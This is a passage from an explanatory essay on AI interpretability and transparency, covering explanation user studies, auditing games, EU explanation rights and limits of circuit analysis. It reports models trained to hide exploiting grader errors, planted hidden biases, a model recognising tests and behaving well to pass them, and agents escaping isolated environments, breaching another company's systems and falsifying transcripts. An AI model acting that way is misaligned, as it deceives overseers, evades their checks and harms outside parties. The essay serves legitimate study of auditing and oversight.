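The researchers suspect that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. If so, the remedy is to change how people use the model, by warning them about unusual cases or asking for their own estimate first. The experiments used laypeople and one simple model, and the effect was weaker for a less odd apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The experiments are also several years old, so it matters whether newer ones agree.

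In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seeing into a model with being able to change its answers. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals with help from an additive model, and showed about half of them graphs of the model's terms. Some participants chose between using the model's predictions unchanged and doing without them. Others had the same choice but could shift each prediction by up to 50 bikes. A third group always saw the predictions and could change them freely.

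When people could make small adjustments, 74% chose to use the model, compared with 51% when they couldn't. Seeing the graphs made little difference, as 64% of people who saw them chose the model, compared with 60% of those who saw a black box. The average error was 128 bikes with no adjustments, 110 with small adjustments and 100 with unrestricted ones. People who saw the graphs averaged an error of 109, compared with 116 for the rest, but this gap could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would need almost 1,300 people to reliably detect an effect that small.

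The model's own average error was only about 80 bikes, so most people who changed its predictions freely would have done better to leave them alone. Being able to adjust the predictions seems to have helped mainly by persuading people to use a model that predicted better than they did, rather than by letting them correct its mistakes.

### When a view inside does help users

Concept bottleneck models, which let a person correct a named concept, should be a better test because the user can check each concept. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tried them with 705 people in two studies, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one study, participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and the model's concepts included time pressure and a request for a reply. In the other, participants told two species of sparrow apart by features such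 as a striped chest. The model was wrong about two of every ten items.

| Help given | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were too small to be statistically clear. But the email study partly contradicts the apartment experiments. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. People can probably check six yes-or-no concepts against an email more easily than they can check a list of weights against an apartment.

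On the sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On the emails, changing concepts made no difference, perhaps because people can disagree about whether an email creates time pressure. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which is significantly better than with the model's answer alone. Some of this rise may come from excluding less motivated people, although doing the same in the email study had no such effect.

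Explanations written by language models may be riskier, because they can be persuasive whether or not the answer is right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an exploratory finding that people followed an AI more often when it explained its answers, and that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a much smaller study of 27 people, whose accuracy when the AI was wrong was about 34% both before and after they saw the explanation.

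Researchers could have more evidence of this kind. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to survey 617 papers on explaining AI from three leading conferences, and found that only 11% included a user study.

### Auditors looking for a planted flaw

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could tell from their model's weights, the same numbers that distracted users, that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the three-bathroom apartment around that error. Auditors are in a similar position, since their job is to look for faults and they have more time than someone pricing one apartment.

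Anthropic tested this in 2025 with an auditing game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit known errors in the automated graders used in its training, and to hide this. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read replies, did not. Because the three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell how much of the difference came from looking inside the model.

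The game also can't be repeated with people who already know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

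With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools didn't look inside the model. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and raised success to between 52% and 58%. The results for five tools that read or changed activations depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

- On models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and that had the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, the tools raised average success from 40% to 47%.
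- On models that learned from example conversations, with the same training against confessing, they made almost no difference.
- On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by almost 4 percentage points.

In one case, a tool helped the agent find a bias without looking inside the models. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When the tool made these models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent noticed this, tested how the models treated people from other companies, and found the bias in 29 of 32 audits.

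Sparse autoencoders helped the agent find a different behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, in 8 of 16 audits instead of 1. But with each of two prompting tools, the agent found it in 15. On models that cheated at programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating. Reading a model's activations accurately was therefore not enough, because the agent still had to work out what the reading meant.

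A planted behaviour may also be easier to read than a natural one. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations didn't improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours.

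The tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The researchers did not let the agent intervene on the model, because it could then have found the answer by experiment. This makes the test a fair measure of the tools' explanations, but real auditors would have no reason to accept that limit.

### Models that auditors can query thoroughly

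Clinical prediction models have far fewer possible inputs than language models, so an auditor can learn a lot from their outputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited every copy three times by querying it for predictions, without access to the weights.

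The language model auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24, so the language model wasn't essential, although it needed less guidance than the script. Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two of the unaltered networks, which made its description of them only slightly more accurate.

The auditor also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something present in the model but small, and 15% of all checkable reports described something the program couldn't find. Even on the eight unaltered models, 21 of 24 audits listed at least one problem. A hospital that received such a list would have to check each item before acting on it.

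Access to a model's internals is more valuable when a flaw may not show in its outputs. If a model takes 25 clinical inputs, an auditor can vary each of them, but nobody can try every conversation with a chatbot. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which prompts and replies alone weren't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. By contrast, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that extra access helped very little in measuring how differently a model treats two groups, which is a property of its outputs.

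The usefulness of a model's internals can vary even between biases of the same general kind. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of language models with planted clinical biases. All three tools that used the models' internals helped the auditor find biases about race, but one of them, steering, made the auditor worse at finding biases about age.

### From finding a flaw to repairing it

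Anthropic's game, AuditBench and the stroke audits all scored auditors on finding the flaw, and none required a repair. In the stroke models, a repair would often have been easy. One kind of flaw lowered a group's log odds of death or disability by 1, so a patient whose risk should have been 50% got a prediction of 27%. An auditor who identifies the group and measures the shift as 0.8 can tell the hospital to add 0.8 to the group's log odds, which raises that patient's prediction to 45%. The hospital can make this correction to the model's output without knowing its weights.

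In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang tested repairs to small networks trained on simulated patients. A well-designed script matched the best repair by a language model. Giving the auditor a tool for running calculations mattered much more than giving it the weights.

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicted hospital discharges from clinical notes. Researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, and found that the model relied on words that openly referred to discharge. They hid those words and retrained the model. Its probabilities then matched real outcomes better, and it made fewer overconfident predictions of discharge, though it sometimes became slightly worse at distinguishing patients who would be discharged from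 those who would not.

Here an explanation did lead to a correction. The researchers learned from it what to remove from the data, and they could act on it because they controlled the training. An outside auditor with the same finding would have needed the model's owner to cooperate, or a regulator with the power to require the change.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

People subject to a decision usually have no access to the model or to an auditor's tools. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish nominal transparency, which only provides information, from effective transparency, which people can understand and use. The Court of Justice of the European Union made a similar distinction in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

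A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too risky. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it.

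The Court held that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not use either to understand what happened to them. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

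Suppose Ben lives in the EU. The lender could send him the complete loan network:

$$s = 2\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) - 3\max(0,\; -x_1 + 2x_2)$$

This describes the model completely, but most applicants wouldn't understand it. The lender could instead write: "Our records show that you earn 50,000 and owe 40,000, which is 80% of your income. We would have approved you if you had owed less than 62.5% of your income." This leaves out the weights and both middle units, but applicants can understand and check it.

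The Court tied the explanation to other GDPR rights, which let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the clerk mistyped Ben's debt, Ben can see the mistake in the lender's letter and object. He would probably have missed it if he had received only the formula, which contains no figures about him.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that some of the information was a trade secret. The Court answered that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see. A company therefore cannot withhold information from an applicant simply by calling it a trade secret, though the applicant may not see all of it.

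The lender can write Ben's letter without mechanistic interpretability. It can change the debt figure, rerun the model and note when the answer changes, even if the model has billions of weights. But this tests only the inputs that somebody thinks to vary. If an earlier network overstated debts in some postcodes, as in the example of a leaking concept, varying the debt figure alone would not reveal the postcode's role. An explanation of the procedure "actually applied" should mention that role, and the lender might have to look inside the model or test more inputs to find it.

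### Interpreting, overriding and explaining under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it.

| | Article 13 | Article 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The deployer, such as a lender | The people who oversee the system, such as loan officers | The person affected, such as Ben |
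| What they get | A system clear enough to interpret its output, with instructions that state its limits | The means to understand, disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system | An explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
| What they don't get from this article | The power to override an output | A duty to explain anything to Ben | A different decision |

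Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The apartment experiments suggest that this requirement matters. A provider could comply with Article 13 by giving loan officers a lot of detail about the model, but that detail could make them worse at noticing which decisions to override. Warning them about unusual applications might improve oversight more than showing them more of the model's weights.

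Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR's right to information doesn't, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output. It covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. It doesn't include a right to contest the decision, so Ben would have to find that right elsewhere.

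The GDPR rights have applied since 2018. The AI Act as published in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 13, 14 and 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal didn't change the date for Article 86, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the proposal would also postpone the rules that define them. A lender's duties under the AI Act may therefore begin later than the dates in the 2024 text.

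### An explanation without a loan

Suppose the clerk made no mistake, and Ben really does earn 50,000 and owe 40,000. The lender's explanation is correct, and it also shows what would have to be different. With his present income, he would have to owe less than 31,250, so he would need to pay off more than 8,750. With his present debt, he would have to earn more than 64,000.

Whether this gives Ben recourse, meaning the ability to get a different outcome, depends on facts the explanation doesn't contain. Ben can spare 300 a month. If we ignore interest, he will have paid off 9,000 after 30 months and will owe 31,000, which is 62% of his income. The network would then give him a score of 0.2 and approve him.

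In the meantime, the lender changes the weight on $h_2$ from −3 to −4, which lowers the cutoff to 60%. When Ben applies again, his score is −1 and the lender refuses him. He had made all the changes listed in the explanation, which was true when he received it. The explanation would have given him recourse only if the lender had also promised to honour the old cutoff long enough for him to reapply.

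A lender can also offer recourse without explaining the refusal. For example, it might approve any refused applicant who finds a guarantor. This would help Ben even if nobody could say why the model had turned him down.

Ben contests the decision when he argues that the lender should not have made it, whereas he can seek recourse even if he accepts that the lender was right. The clerk's mistake gave him strong grounds for contesting the decision, and he didn't need to pay off any debt. With correct figures, he would have to challenge the rule itself, perhaps by showing that people with his level of debt usually repay, and only the lender has the data for that.

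Some explanations give a person grounds for contesting a decision but no recourse. Suppose the lender's model also used age, and a 70-year-old woman was told that it would have approved her at 50. She could not meet that condition, but she would know that her age decided the outcome. Where the law forbids age discrimination in lending, that might be what she needs to challenge the decision.

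## Which assumptions interpretability research shares with the transparency ideal

Ananny and Crawford wrote about disclosure, in which an organisation lets outsiders see its records, code or data. Interpretability researchers usually have the whole network already, often because they work for the company that trained it, and are trying to understand it. An argument against relying on disclosure therefore applies to interpretability only where both depend on the same assumptions. Six assumptions look similar enough to compare.

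| Assumption in interpretability research | Counterpart in the transparency ideal |
|---|---|
| A network has one true mechanism, which research can discover | The truth about a system lies inside it |
| The network divides into parts that people can understand | What is inside will make sense to those who look |
| An accurate view of the mechanism amounts to understanding it | Seeing is knowing |
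| A fixed network is the right thing to study | The code and data are the right things to open |
| Findings reach someone able and willing to act | An audience will use what it sees |
| More insight means more safety | More openness means better conduct |

### One mechanism to discover

Mechanistic interpretability researchers originally took the first assumption for granted. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues' 2021 description of the field's goal, which was to reverse engineer a language model much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. But a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code, so something other than source code has to make one explanation of the network the right one.

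Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that handles new inputs well has learned structures that produce its answers, and that an idealised account of those structures exists and can be extracted. They call this account the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation step by step, not just in the answers it gives.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's own standards pick out a single explanation. An invented network shows how they can fail to. Suppose the lender checks applicants with two credit agencies and wants to flag an application when the agencies disagree. Let $a$ be 1 if the first agency reports a default and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be the same for the second. The network has four middle units:

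$$h_1 = \max(0,\; a-b) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; b-a)$$

$$h_3 = \max(0,\; a+b) \qquad h_4 = \max(0,\; a+b-1)$$

$$s = h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$$

It flags the application if $s$ is above 0.5. The score is 2 when the agencies disagree and 0 when they agree.

If we delete $h_3$ and $h_4$, every decision stays the same. The two remaining units form a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and we can explain it as "one agency reports a default and the other doesn't, whichever way round". If we delete $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead, every decision also stays the same, but the explanation becomes "at least one agency reports a default, but not both".

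Each explanation passes a standard test, because its circuit makes the same decisions as the full network, but the two lead to different expectations about edits. If the lender wants to stop flagging cases where only the second agency reports a default, someone who believes the first explanation will delete $h_2$, which is active in exactly those cases. But $h_3$ is still active, so the score falls only from 2 to 1 and the network still flags them. The network actually uses both methods at once, and a researcher can pass the test without discovering this.

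Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. One computed the same function as the lender's, with two middle layers of three units each. In that network, the researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might carry it out. To check a place, they copied its activations from one run into another and saw whether the output changed as it should if that place carried out the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

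Larger networks had more explanations. As the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

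These totals count the same algorithm in two groups of units as two explanations, so they overstate the number of distinct explanations. The networks are also toy models. But even if we count each algorithm only once, two different algorithms fit one network perfectly. On the use of toy models, Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

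They discuss two responses to this problem. Researchers could adopt stricter standards, under which an explanation has to account for every part of the network, including those it leaves out. This would rule out both partial explanations of the lender's network. Or researchers could stop asking for a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those predictions also match when somebody interferes with a system, whereas the two explanations of the lender's network give different predictions for what happens when somebody deletes $h_2$.

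Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it and what for. They quote a saying from the field that "there is no such thing as interpreting a neural network", only interpreting it at a given scale of precision. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a coarser account than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

Interpretability researchers partly share this assumption. They have better grounds than disclosure advocates for believing there is something definite to find, because a network's weights determine what it computes, whereas no file determines how an institution behaves. But they don't yet have good grounds for expecting their methods to produce a single account of it.

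### Parts that people can understand

A unique explanation would still be of little use if nobody could understand its parts. For years the evidence suggested that the parts would be hard to understand, because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers built sparse autoencoders largely to separate those concepts.

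In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped produce some of the original findings, including a famous neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. The essay now attributes much of the mess in that image classifier to design flaws that overloaded the later layers and to weak interpretability tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

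For language models, Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B that counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. According to the essay, many of the remaining oddities come from neurons that grow by association. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

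The essay drew excited praise and some sharp replies, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts, who has defended interpretability against its sceptics, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did nothing to make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

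Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because identifying a neuron's function is different from explaining how the network uses its output. In the loan network, we knew what both units measured but still had to combine them to find the cutoff. That took a little algebra with two units and would take much more with thousands.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, gives an idea of how many there are to combine. A technical paper by Cammarata's colleagues had kept only the most active neurons in parts of one model, about 7.8% of them, and found that its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in error and tested 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If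 Cammarata's 90% also held there, a full account of one token in the largest model would involve some 257,000 neurons with one main job each, and about 29,000 others. The rise was much smaller in some families, only 1.4-fold in Granite. The study also measured only how many neurons matter, without testing whether their labels are right.

Some practical evidence supports Cammarata's view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked single neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. This is a good result for parts that need no extra training, and it suggests that many labels describe something real, but it doesn't show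 that anyone can put the parts together.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and grants that combinations of neurons may matter more than it allows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are just as open about the wider assumption. They define alien concepts as ones that a model relies on and people can't grasp in any translation. They accept that mechanistic interpretability may be a poor route to safety if important behaviour depends on many of these concepts. They offer no argument that it doesn't depend on them, and call for someone to prove or refute the assumption.

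Most mechanistic interpretability research therefore shares the second assumption with the transparency ideal, but researchers state it as a conjecture and try to test it. Advocates of disclosure have seldom had a way to test it.

### Full reverse engineering or narrower aims

Two leading teams have stopped organising their work around these first two assumptions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team would now choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on practical test tasks, which it calls proxy tasks.

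Their experience with sparse autoencoders was part of the reason. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these could rebuild a model's activations from a few features, but afterwards couldn't tell how much a better score mattered. They learned much more from trying to use the features. They had expected a classifier built from interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

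Nanda and colleagues illustrate the new approach with an example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without fully understanding how the model recognises a test or what else the vector affects.

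Because of that gap, the 8% can be read in two ways. The steering may have revealed misconduct that the model would otherwise have hidden, or it may have disturbed something else, such as the model's caution. Researchers can check this by steering with unrelated vectors of the same size. Even a partial answer was more useful to Anthropic than an uninformative score of 0%.

A year later Anthropic's team also changed course. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a move away from fully understanding networks and towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons differ somewhat from DeepMind's. A complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey also stresses that the need for such research has become urgent. Developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, and newer models do more of their reasoning without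 writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and the causes need to be investigated.

Both teams still do some basic science, and DeepMind's team doesn't ask others to give up on reverse engineering. One commenter on the DeepMind post objected to the change, arguing that the most important discoveries can't be justified in advance by their uses, since Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from limited improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler ones that never look inside the model, the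 work that survives will be whatever scored well, which may not have taught anyone much.

Someone who subtracts a vector to repair a test doesn't need to believe in one true mechanism or in a network made of understandable parts. The transparency critique of those beliefs therefore applies much more to Cammarata and the older programme than to the pragmatists. The pragmatists instead face Joshi and colleagues' objection that, without an explanation, they can't predict where their methods will fail.

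### Seeing and understanding

The criticism in the title of Ananny and Crawford's paper, *Seeing without knowing*, is weakest against mechanistic interpretability, because researchers in that field usually test a proposed mechanism by changing it rather than only observing it.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), for example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. After examining the activations, they proposed that features for harm and refusal together made the model pay less attention to the right answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back up to 93%, which supported this explanation.

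Ananny and Crawford ask for something like intervention when they distinguish watching a system change from experimenting with it. Interventions also have limits. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that passed intervention-based tests, and edits at randomly chosen places can work as well as edits at places researchers had singled out. But a failed intervention can refute an explanation, and researchers who only observe a system don't have that chance.

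The field's newest tools bring back some of the old problem, because people mainly read the tools' output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a pair of language models to put activations into words. The first describes the activations, and the second tries to rebuild them from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable.

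In principle, the first model could write "blue" whenever the activations indicate deception, as long as the second learned to read "blue" that way. The pair would score well but mislead human readers. Both start as copies of the model they describe, which should favour ordinary English, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They also confirmed their main findings with other methods, and didn't rely on the descriptions alone when these suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but hadn't said so. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a given description, and that the describing model may invent the thoughts it reports.

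Interpretability researchers mostly don't make this assumption. People make it when they read a tool's output and have no means of testing it, like a regulator who receives a list of labelled features or a developer in a hurry.

### The network as the object of study

Ananny and Crawford advise looking across a system, at its people and institutions as well as its code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability conflicts with this advice because it requires explanations to concern the model alone. They acknowledge that "only systems behave", and that a chatbot or an agent combines a model with prompts, tools, search procedures and sometimes other models. Studying the model alone therefore won't explain how the whole system behaves.

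Much of what matters in an incident can lie outside the network. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026 escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's report on the breach states that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier, had it been running. Even complete knowledge of the agents' weights would not reveal that. The agents also used a shared message board, so even a perfect account of one agent at one moment would have covered only part of what happened.

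Smart and Kasirzadeh argue in *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) that some model outputs need a "socio-structural explanation", which shows how social conditions helped to produce them. Their example is a racially biased algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost of care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients got lower scores.

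Two equally ill patients might have future healthcare costs of 10,000 and 7,000 because the second finds it harder to get appointments. If a model predicts both costs accurately and patients need a predicted cost above 8,000 to get extra care, only the first gets it. An interpretability researcher who examined the model could find every part working properly, since both predictions are accurate. The error is using cost to stand for need, and it hurts one group more than another because of how the health system treats them.

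Researchers can reply that somebody has to explain the network, and that sociologists and hospital managers can't. This is fair as long as nobody mistakes an explanation of the model for an explanation of the outcome. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a separate field could study whole systems. Interpretability can also find traces of some social causes, as when a model's figure for debt contains hidden information about an applicant's postcode.

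The word "fixed" is becoming less accurate. Methods such as preventative steering use findings about a model's internals during training, and Lindsey wants interpretability to help predict how training will shape a model's later behaviour. The field is now studying how networks change, but its subject is still mostly the networks themselves. Interpretability research shares this assumption with the transparency ideal more fully than it shares the other five, and mechanistic interpretability shares it by definition.

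### Somebody who will act

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. According to Henry, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, some of which the agents had falsified. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry concludes that the model could have been interpreted but wasn't, while accepting that current tools might have struggled with such a long and complicated episode. Better tools would not have helped the investigators, because they couldn't run the model.

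Researchers inside the companies are much better placed to act on what they find. When Lindsey's team found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was recognising its tests, their colleagues could retrain the model or delay its release. Anthropic also runs monitors based on its interpretability tools, though Lindsey considers them not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. These researchers hardly need to assume that someone can act on their findings. It is less certain that the company will be willing to, because delaying a release costs it money and nobody outside may ever hear of the finding.

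The assumption matters most in proposals to use interpretability for accountability. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), one of the most explicit, proposes that developers build models out of traceable parts and keep permanent logs linking decisions to circuits. Auditors could follow a decision back through the model, certifiers could repeat standard tests on each new version, and a regulator could confirm that a model's rules comply with discrimination law.

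Unlike many calls for transparency, this one has a specified audience, and some of the people in it have power. An insurer can refuse to cover a model and a hospital can buy from someone else, without having to shame a developer into acting. This partly meets Kemper and Kolkman's demand for a critical audience, at least in principle.

But Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary tools, training and institutions don't exist at scale. They also warn of "explanation theater", persuasive stories about a model that fail under scrutiny. An insurer without interpretability experts can't tell such a story from a sound explanation and would have to trust whoever wrote the report, often someone the developer pays. The plan also gives Ben no way to reopen his file.

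Interpretability research partly shares this assumption. Researchers who work for a model's owner have little need for it, but people who want interpretability to serve regulators, customers or the public depend on it as much as advocates of disclosure do. Ananny and Crawford's criticism applies to this second group with little change.

### Does more insight bring more safety?

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions the last assumption. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or an absence of discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those ends, but people who define the problem as opacity treat interpretability as the only solution and stop looking for others. If we worry that a lender discriminates, for instance, we can compare how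 it treats similar applicants from different groups, even if no one can explain its model.

The lender's case supports Krishnan, and so does the stroke audit, in which querying the models was enough to find nearly every planted flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a harder case, because it behaved differently when it noticed a test, and its outputs alone showed a misalignment rate of 0%. Krishnan was writing about algorithms that sort and score, which don't usually detect whether they are being observed. For models that do, evidence from their internals may be the only way to check the evidence from their outputs. Her advice to start from the goal still holds, and DeepMind's proxy tasks come close to following it.

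Insight into a model can also improve safety by making people less confident that the model is safe. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Their evidence suggests that most of the methods they tested hid the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who had checked only the models' answers would have thought them safer than they were.

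A better understanding of networks may also help companies build more powerful ones sooner. In the discussion of DeepMind's post, one commenter pointed out that curiosity about how intelligence works also drove much of the progress in AI, including the progress that now worries people. It is unclear how this balances against the gains for safety, and the answer probably varies from one finding to another.

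A more immediate danger is selective transparency, which Sharkey and colleagues warn about. A company could show the findings that make its models look well understood and withhold the rest. Because several explanations can fit one network, it could do this without stating anything false. For example, the lender's model might have two circuits, one based on debt and the other on postcode, either of which would produce the same decisions by itself. The lender could show a regulator the debt circuit, demonstrate that it reproduces every decision, and never mention the postcode circuit.

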